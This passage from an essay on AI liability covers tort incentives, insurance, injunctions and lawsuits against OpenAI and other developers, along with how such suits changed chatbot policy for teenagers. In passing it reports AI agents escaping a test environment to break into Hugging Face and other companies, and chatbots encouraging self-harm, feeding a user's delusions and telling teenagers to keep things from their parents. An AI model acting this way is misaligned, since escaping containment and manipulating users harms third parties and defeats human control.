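| Pays after any disaster | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Pays after any disaster, but only if it was careless | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Pays only for disasters the measure would have prevented | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

Only the second rule would lead the company to spend the money. The third is closer to the ordinary law of causation, and victims might do even worse under it in practice. The measure would prevent only one disaster in five, so without better evidence they could not show that it would probably have prevented theirs. Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency therefore works only if judges are as lenient about causation as Calabresi was.

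A company that has already caused a ruinous accident is even more dangerous. It has little left to lose while it waits for the judgment, and Ramakrishnan fears it would gamble by racing to build a more powerful model.

### Weil's alternative

Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. As Ramakrishnan summarises his argument, a developer is negligent only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. If a model does harm in a way that science can't yet predict or prevent, there is no such precaution, and the developer pays nothing for having released it. Under strict liability, a developer would have to weigh the whole risk before deciding whether to release the model.

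Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. But *Lance* applies only if the company knew or should have known of the danger, so Weil still has a point about risks that no reasonable developer would have discovered.

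Ramakrishnan's other objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a company must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine, it will train the model to say less about doses, and many patients will lose useful answers. Weil would subsidise beneficial development instead. But a general subsidy wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer could take the money and still avoid the risky answers.

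Strict liability alone doesn't help when the company can't pay. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that the company can pay for, set according to the uninsurable disaster it risked at the same time. The following numbers are invented. Releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also carries a 20% chance of a $100 million accident with the same underlying cause. To make the developer face the full $1 billion in advance, a court that sees the smaller accident should award

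$1 billion ÷ 0.2 = $5 billion

in punitive damages, on top of the $100 million in compensation.

The idea suits dangers that first show up in frequent, smaller accidents whose damages the company can pay. The break-ins may be an example, since a model that escapes a test and hacks a small company has shown a failing that could do far more harm in a stronger model. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1% instead of 20%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the company could not pay. The jury would also need an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the award wrong by the same factor.

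The law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 50 times. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

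### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism applies to both negligence and strict liability. A developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, and it may also help victims prove causation. For example, a developer that offers a model only through its own servers can record who used it for a cyberattack, but downloaded copies leave no such record. The threat of liability therefore gives the developer a reason to let anyone download the model, which is riskier. Negligence partly offsets this, because a jury can find that releasing the model that way was careless.

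Anthropic's disclosures show how much lawsuits depend on voluntary investigation. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, so by telling them, Anthropic gave them the facts they would need to sue. Weil's punitive damages would make such disclosures much more expensive, since a minor incident could cost the company billions.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but he doubts this would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging too quickly, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

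### Contracts and insurance

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries instead that courts could halt software-driven growth by applying tort law to AI. He credits software with much of America's growth over the past two decades, and software companies have mostly escaped tort liability by disclaiming it in their terms of service. He would prefer AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims.

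A reader replied under the essay that Ball's contracts don't deal with injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. The companies that Claude broke into, for example, had not agreed to anything. The contracts could promise compensation to bystanders, but two companies bargaining with each other have little reason to include it.

Ball doesn't claim that contracts would cover a catastrophe. He thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses, and suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Insurance could correct the incentive in the $20 million example. An insurer that covered the whole $50 billion would save $50 million on average if the developer took the measure. If it passed on, say, $30 million of that as a discount, both would gain.

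Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that don't involve a company's products, where market pressure does little. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the paper, wants a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally they would use a single specialised insurer that they jointly own, and the law would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

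A single insurer couldn't lose customers to rivals that charged too little, as insurers in other industries have. It would still have to set prices without past catastrophes to learn from, and give discounts for safety measures only to developers that actually took them. Critics point to insurers that encouraged clients to comply only on paper or to hide information.

The law might also limit what developers and their insurers have to pay. The 1957 regime for nuclear accidents capped the industry's liability at the most insurance it could buy. As Kierans and colleagues note, the cap helps ensure that victims get some money quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage. Victims or taxpayers have to bear any loss above the cap.

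## Suing before the harm occurs

For the most serious AI risks, damages and insurance payments come too late. Money can't help people killed in a pandemic that someone started with a model's advice, and after a permanent loss of human control there may be no court left to award damages. Developers partly concede this. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in a November 2026 filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, four nonprofits cited the filing in their suit to halt frontier development (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

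Anyone who fears such a harm needs an injunction before it happens. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, a preliminary injunction that lasts until the end of the case, or a permanent injunction in the final judgment.

### What a judge needs before acting

In April 2026 a woman suing anonymously in San Francisco obtained a temporary restraining order against OpenAI. Her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to keep him off all OpenAI products and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. Three days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged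 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

She had a good case on each of the usual conditions for a court order. She had standing, because the danger was to her personally and blocking the account might reduce it. Her claim was ripe, meaning it did not depend on a chain of future events that might never happen. Fear alone is not enough for an order, but she was already suing OpenAI and could point to a legal right. The harm was irreparable, because money could not undo an attack on her. A judge also compares what each side would suffer if the decision turned out to be wrong, and the order burdened OpenAI very little because it had already suspended the account.

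Federal judges apply a similar test. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. Most federal suits over AI's future dangers would fail before a judge applied that test.

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer who lives in Hawaii and represented himself, asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state. His claims included public nuisance and defective design. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint for lack of standing. Under Supreme Court precedent, a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The judge quoted Hunt's complaint and emphasized words such as "could" and "may" in its claims that AI could disrupt Hawaii's professional jobs and may misrepresent its culture. Hunt also had not shown that he was in more danger than anyone else in Hawaii,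 and the expertise in AI safety that he cited doesn't give a plaintiff a personal stake.

The judge also doubted that the order would help, since other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though it was unclear how much new rules would slow warming. The judge answered that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge by statute, but Hunt had no such statute to rely on. A legislature could make suits like his easier by passing one, though a federal plaintiff would still need a concrete injury. The judge let Hunt amend most of his claims. OpenAI raised the same objections the following month, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

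Plaintiffs in a proposed class action had already made a request like Hunt's in 2023. They asked a federal court in California to freeze OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The next year a judge in the same district dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

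A better complaint than Hunt's would focus more on catastrophe than on tourism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring certainty. But the way federal courts have measured risk works better for small dangers to many people than for a single danger to everyone.

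In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate the rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so about

500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5

of them would get cancer because of the rule, and the chance that at least one would was about 92%. A catastrophe that kills everybody or nobody doesn't add up in this way. If its probability is 1%, the chance that it injures at least one member of a group is still 1%, however many members the group has. The fact that everyone shares the danger isn't fatal by itself, since the Supreme Court has allowed suits over widely shared injuries that were concrete. It just means that a large membership doesn't help.

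Even an injured plaintiff may be unable to get an injunction in federal court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), unrelated to the OpenAI suit of that name, police had choked a driver until he passed out. He could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Parents whose child has died have the same difficulty, because ChatGPT can't hurt that child again. Hugging Face could more plausibly argue that escaped agents might harm it again.

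### Why plaintiffs prefer state courts

The Constitution's standing rule binds only federal courts, and some state courts require less. Hunt argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court would have accepted his expertise, but he had filed in federal court. If he had filed in state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the suit to federal court. But a federal judge who found that Hunt lacked standing would usually have sent the case back to state court, where Hawaii's rules would have applied.

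The four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed in San Francisco. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The US Supreme Court rejected one a year later in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, holding that an organisation can't gain standing simply by spending money. So whether the nonprofits' case is heard at all may depend on the choice of court. The companies can still argue that these groups exist to campaign about technology and would have spent the money anyway.

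The groups also avoided part of Hunt's problem by suing five developers at once. If they win, a user can't simply switch from one American frontier company to another, though foreign developers could continue.

An attorney general faces fewer hurdles, because a state enforcing its own law doesn't need to lose money first. California's unfair competition law lets a judge restrain a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. In his September motion against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general argues that because a Florida statute expressly authorises injunctions, the state need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). California's courts don't go that far, but if the government shows that it will probably win under such a statute, they presume that the danger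 to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, who can try to rebut this.

Public nuisance is the doctrine with the longest record of stopping harm in advance. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued over a hazardous waste dump above an abandoned coal mine. Experts warned of leaks and explosions, but no disaster had happened, and the state had licensed the site. The Illinois Supreme Court still upheld an order to close the dump and remove the waste. The court required a high probability of injury. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought this standard was too rigid. He wrote that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

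Ryan's view is close to Hand's formula for negligence, and it is far more useful to a plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe than the majority's. A 2% chance of disaster would almost certainly be too small under the majority's rule, but Ryan's would let a judge act on it if the loss were large enough. However, Ryan's view was one judge's opinion, and the plaintiffs in *Wilsonville* had evidence about known chemicals in a known place. Experts on AI disagree by large factors about the probability of catastrophe, and a judge who multiplies an enormous loss by a very uncertain probability can justify almost any order.

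OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law does not apply to "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex reported in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The Hawaii judge didn't rule on this argument. *Wilsonville* helps to answer the objection that the harm is only potential, but the objection that the product is lawful is stronger. Oklahoma's highest court accepted that objection in 2021, when it threw out the state's opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

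### The eight suits of 14 October 2026

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI that day. Arizona's is the only Democrat among them. Most of their allegations concern harm that has already occurred. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

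The complaints differ in detail. Iowa's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona's attorney general alleges that it gets teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Nebraska's attorney general also relies on a state law governing the design of online services for children, and West Virginia's attorney general sued eight OpenAI companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

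The states want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want judges to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT behaves, particularly with young users. Finally, they want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

News reports attribute this demand to the states as a group without naming the ones that make it. Hindustan Times and Geo News report that OpenAI would have to "ensure" alignment, while The Free Press Journal reports that it would have to "show" it. An order to ensure alignment would probably amount to a ban, because no developer can yet guarantee how a self-improving model will behave. If the order were to show alignment, a judge would have to decide how much evidence is enough, with no accepted test.

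The demand is also the hardest to connect to the rest of the case. Judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. If Iowa proves that OpenAI misled parents, a judge would naturally order it to stop misleading them and perhaps to verify ages. The nuisance claim offers a better basis for a limit on research, but the state would have to show that self-improving models, and not only ChatGPT, endanger its residents. Even then, an Iowa judge couldn't confine the effects of an order about training to the state. The judge can keep ChatGPT away from children in Iowa, but a company trains a model once for everyone.

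Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, called waiting for Congress "foolish" when members had submitted more than 150 bills and few had reached a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said at the same event that the suits were not meant to impede AI, which he expects to cure cancer. That is hard to reconcile with a limit on self-improving models, unless he thinks OpenAI can meet the condition.

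OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it would keep improving them. It intends the product for people aged 13 and over, and requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. It added that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. This is a weak response to the allegations, because the suits are about the few teenagers who spend hours a day in conversation, and the average can be low even with them included.

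### Florida and California

Florida's attorney general sued first, on 1 June, naming OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The complaint has ten counts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

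By the time the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, the break-in at Hugging Face had given it much better evidence of danger. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida, make OpenAI warn users of its risks at every login, and bar the chatbot from referring to itself in the first person.

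The state's lawyers base their argument about danger on statements from people inside the industry. They quote Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as WUSF reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). This wording is unusually useful to a lawyer seeking an injunction, because "irreversible" and "very near term" correspond to the tests of irreparable and imminent harm. The state's lawyers also write that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

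Hunt also quoted industry leaders, and it didn't help him. Florida can rely on a statute and a list of real incidents, so a judge could give the leaders' warnings more weight. OpenAI can answer that a board member's prediction isn't proof, and that people who call for rules often want them to cover every developer. Its spokesman has made the second point to several states, asking for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

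OpenAI also announced, on the Friday before Florida filed, that it had paused training its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. A defendant usually can't end a case by stopping voluntarily, because it could start again. But the pause may make an injunction seem less urgent to a judge. Florida can argue in response that an order would barely burden OpenAI while it isn't training those models. That argument works for a short injunction but is much weaker for one that lasts until the end of a long trial.

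California's suit of 16 November depends least on predictions. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Other attorneys general had made part of this case in August in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), complaining that OpenAI had run the agent without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and had never confirmed that the environment was sealed.

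Bonta's nuisance claim concerns unsafe development and testing rather than the sale of ChatGPT, so the objection that succeeded in Oklahoma is weaker here. He argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The injunction matters far more than the penalties, which IBTimes UK reports as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the roughly 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, each defendant would pay about $200,000 (80 × $2,500). The total would be much larger if the court also counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

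OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Being singled out is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence, since one company's carelessness doesn't excuse another's.

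The limits on development that these plaintiffs want are quite different:

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| The eight states, as a group | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned |
| California | OpenAI | Changes to how it develops and tests models |
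| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | No models more capable than each company's current best |

The nonprofits would also prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Under their main limit, which looks the clearest, a judge would have to decide whether a model is more capable than its predecessor when it is better at medicine but worse at hacking. Florida's version leaves that question to an outside reviewer, whom somebody would have to choose. An order about testing, such as one requiring OpenAI to check a test environment's internet connections before every run, would prevent fewer dangers than any of these, but a judge could tell much more easily whether the company had obeyed it.

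### Musk's suit was both too early and too late

In 2024, Elon Musk sued to prevent OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. He had given the company $38 million when it was a nonprofit. Musk said that he had donated for the safe development of AI and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed that purpose.

Others who cared about safety filed friend-of-the-court briefs. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, supported Musk's request for a preliminary injunction in December 2024, arguing that the conversion would weaken OpenAI's duty to the public. Twelve former employees filed a brief the following April, describing the nonprofit's control as central to the company's mission and to how it had recruited staff. Federal judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction. Briefs like these can help represent that interest, which a business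 rival is badly placed to do.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already refused the injunction in March 2025. She found that Musk had not shown he was likely to win, though she offered him an early trial on part of the case. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, according to PPC Land, and the trial began six months later. When a court refuses an early order, the act the plaintiff sued to prevent may happen before trial.

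On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. He had sued more than a year before the restructuring was complete, but the deadline for a claim runs from the events behind it, and OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal. Anyone who wants to stop a gradual change faces a serious danger, because a judge may find the first steps too harmless to justify an order, and a jury may later decide that the deadline ran from those steps.

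The trial also didn't give safety advocates the hearing that some of them wanted. When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, Gonzalez Rogers sent the jurors out and told him not to mention extinction again. The legal question was whether the founders had broken their promises to a donor, and Encode and the former employees could not change it. They depended on Musk's claim, and the verdict on his delay in suing left their arguments about safety undecided.

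The attorneys general of California and Delaware were better placed to challenge OpenAI's conversion, because they supervise charities and did not have to prove that anyone had promised them anything. They could complicate or even halt the conversion, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). They did not need to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring proceed under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, as Shopifreaks reported in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months after the restructuring.

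## How a case changes behaviour without a judgment

OpenAI presumably accepted the California attorney general's safety commitments because it knew he could sue. The Open Society Justice Initiative reports the view that legal action is often "most successful when it works as an unfulfilled threat". After a suit begins, a company may change its product long before a court rules. OpenAI and Character.AI both restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots before any jury had decided a claim over a user's death.

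Campaigners hope that such changes will shift a norm, a shared expectation about how a responsible company behaves. A norm has shifted when people outside the lawsuit follow the new expectation and keep doing so after the publicity fades. Suppose the new norm is that a chatbot shouldn't tell a child it loves her. A researcher could check whether companies that nobody sued have changed their policies, and whether legislatures have written the rule into law. Professional standards are another sign. Chapman and colleagues note that the standards bodies ISO and IEEE have begun to set criteria for systems that check users' ages. To measure a change in public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the suit.

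A change in practice can also affect later cases, even if no court has ruled. Competitors' practices are evidence of what reasonable care requires, so once OpenAI offers parental controls, a family suing a company without them has a stronger negligence claim.

### Three kinds of impact

The Open Society Justice Initiative argues that counting only wins and losses misses much of what a lawsuit does. After hundreds of interviews in 11 countries, its researchers sorted the effects into three categories:

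- **Material impact** is a direct change for the people in the case or their community, such as compensation or the disclosure of information. When a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked, the woman who had sued got a material benefit.
- **Instrumental impact** is a change in law, policy, legal doctrine or institutions. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*, which treated a chatbot app as a product, is an example.
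- **Non-material impact** is a change in attitudes, public debate or the plaintiffs' sense of their own power. Megan Garcia went from being a bereaved mother to advising legislators on chatbots.

The researchers warn that it is often impossible to show that a case caused a later change, or even that the two are correlated. They also interviewed more litigators than judges or journalists, which biases their evidence. Plaintiffs in the same case sometimes gave opposite accounts of its effects.

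### What a campaign can gain from losing

Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) treats lawsuits as one part of a longer political fight. McCann, a political scientist, studied more than a dozen American campaigns for pay equity, which meant raising wages in jobs done mostly by women to match comparable jobs done mostly by men, and interviewed over 140 union and feminist activists. He found that legal action gave the activists a language of rights in which to define their cause, even where the courts failed to correct wage discrimination. In the best-known example, a federal appeals court overturned the union's victory in Washington state in 1985, but within months the state agreed to about $100 million in pay rises anyway.

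McCann calls this process legal mobilisation, which begins when people claim something they want as a right. His later essay, *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements*, divides the pay equity campaigns into four stages. Activists first organised around a claim of right, often prompted by a lawsuit. They then used legal pressure to bargain for new policies. Next they fought over whether those policies would be carried out. Finally, the campaigns had indirect effects, including new movements. The chatbot campaign has reached the third stage, the fight over implementation, since parents have been promised controls and are now arguing about whether the controls work.

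Other scholars define success more narrowly. Gerald Rosenberg, who measures whether people comply with court rulings, finds only modest effects and compares litigation to flypaper because it attracts activists and then traps them. McCann accepts that courts alone can rarely force a big change quickly, but he thinks Rosenberg overlooks what happens outside them. McCann's own approach can overstate the effects of litigation because it draws on the memories of activists, and those who spent years on a lawsuit have reasons to remember it as worthwhile.

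The law professor Douglas NeJaime argues in *Winning Through Losing* (Balkinization, 2011) that even a clear defeat can help. After the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers*, gay rights groups used the decision to provoke outrage and raise money. At least 21 state advocacy organisations formed before the Court reversed itself in 2003. Advocates also turned to state courts and legislatures, and 11 states decriminalised sodomy, eight of them through the courts.

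Those numbers don't show that the defeat sped up reform. Between 1961 and the *Bowers* decision in 1986, 26 states dropped their sodomy laws, about one a year. The next 11 took 17 years, about two every three years. The remaining states were probably harder to persuade, so reform might have been even slower without the outrage. But the movement may only have limited the damage from the defeat.

NeJaime says that a loss helps only under some conditions. Advocates need supporters they can mobilise and another venue for their argument. After *Bowers* they could turn to the states, but a state constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage would have closed off that state's courts and legislature. Similarly, if Congress pre-empted state AI rules, an AI safety group that lost in court could no longer turn to a sympathetic California legislature.

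*The Upside of Losing* describes people who sue knowing that a defeat could be useful, because a sympathetic plaintiff who loses shows the public what the law permits. The bereaved parents would be well placed to show this, though no lawyer should take their case in order to lose it.

### Five ways a suit puts pressure on a company

Discovery can bring out company documents that influence people even without a judgment. Exhibits from the lawsuits over social media addiction showed that YouTube aimed in 2018 to increase its number of habitual users. According to Chapman and colleagues, other documents showed that safety features reach far more people when they are on by default. An expert told Bloomberg Law that legislators have already used emails and documents from those cases in hearings.

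But companies can respond by learning less, as Ramakrishnan feared. Chapman and colleagues report that companies are ending research into the harms of their designs because plaintiffs use it as evidence. Lawyers in the tobacco and social media industries have advised researchers to avoid particular topics.

**Publicity.** A complaint is usually public as soon as it is filed, so it can embarrass a company long before discovery. McCann's essay calls attracting media attention one of the most important uses of litigation. It also describes Gwendolyn Leachman's finding that reporters pay more attention to a movement's lawyers than to its grassroots activists, which gives the lawyers more power to set the movement's agenda.

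**Insurers and investors.** An insurer can demand safeguards before it renews a policy, and an investor can pay less for a company with large unresolved claims. So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A developer without cover has more reason to be careful, but it also has no insurer that might inspect its safeguards. There is little public evidence that insurers or investors demanded the changes for teenagers described below.

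A defendant can agree in a settlement to change its product without admitting fault. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* reports that a settlement between Meta and a group of states creates binding protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram. Important decisions about how to implement and evaluate the protections remain, so the institute has made nine recommendations for independent oversight. A bereaved family could negotiate similar promises, but it would be far less able than a state to check that the company kept them.

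A lawsuit gives legislators a witness, a set of facts and an example of a gap in the law, but it doesn't secure the votes to pass a bill. Axios reported that the White House tried to defeat a Utah bill that would have made AI developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans, even as chatbot suits were increasing the pressure on Congress.

### What changed after the chatbot suits

| Date | Event |
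|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, which announces safety features the same day |
| January 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla introduces California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243 |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules, and 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about child safety |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
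| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children from chatbot harms |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent testify to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| 28 October 2025 | US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
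| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Character.AI and Google settle with Garcia |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

#### OpenAI's parental controls

The timing suggests that the Raines' suit affected OpenAI's behaviour. On the day they filed, OpenAI published a post about helping people "when they need it most" (Belanger, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*, 2025). A week later it promised parental controls (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025), and it launched them 34 days after the filing (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could reduce sensitive content and decide whether ChatGPT remembered past chats. They could also set hours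 when the teenager couldn't use it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*, 2025).

OpenAI faced other pressures that month. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a *New York Times* article by a mother whose 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen's Suicide* (2025) cites growing scrutiny by regulators and the Reuters report that Meta's rules allowed flirtatious conversations with children. OpenAI also wrote that it was already working on recognising distress, though this does not mean it had already planned parental controls.

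Meta offers a rough comparison because the Raines had not sued it, yet it also promised changes for distressed teenagers, as the headline of *OpenAI, Meta Vow to Fix AI Chatbots for Distressed Teens* indicates. Meta may have feared being sued next, but the Reuters report is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had probably already started some of the work, and the suit made it commit to a date. The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could test this by asking in discovery when OpenAI started designing the controls.

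#### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI gave up much more. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chats for them by 25 November 2025. This removed the feature at the centre of Garcia's suit, about a year after she filed it and six months after Conway let most of it proceed.

The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Senate bill, introduced a day earlier, is another plausible cause. Parents who had sued chatbot companies helped to publicise the bill, and much of the news coverage was about their cases. The suits therefore probably contributed a great deal, although mostly through journalists and politicians.

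#### The parents' testimony

All three parents who testified in September had sued a chatbot company. They could have told their stories without suing, but their suits had made them publicly known and put detailed allegations on record. The hearing is one of the clearest effects of the litigation. The hearing's effect on the law is harder to see, since Congress had passed no general AI law by late 2026.

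#### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law, which followed one lawsuit, makes others easier to bring.

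Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it with him. The Raines' suit came too late to inspire the bill but may have helped in the final votes that September. California legislators had been regulating children's use of technology for years, so a similar bill might well have appeared without either family. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Both bills had the same publicity, so publicity can't be why the milder one became law.

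#### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI automatically moves users into ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The teen version blocks romantic and sexual chats and restricts content about suicide and self-harm. It may not suggest that it has feelings for the user or is conscious, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). An OpenAI executive said the aim was to keep teenagers safe even if their parents never set up controls.

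The ban on simulated feelings closely matches what the families had complained about. Three months earlier, Chapman and colleagues had also recommended that courts order a version without human-like features as the default for minors. But the launch came almost a year after the Raines sued, when SB 243 was in force and OpenAI had already introduced age prediction and rules for users under 18. The suits may have influenced the design without determining when OpenAI released it.

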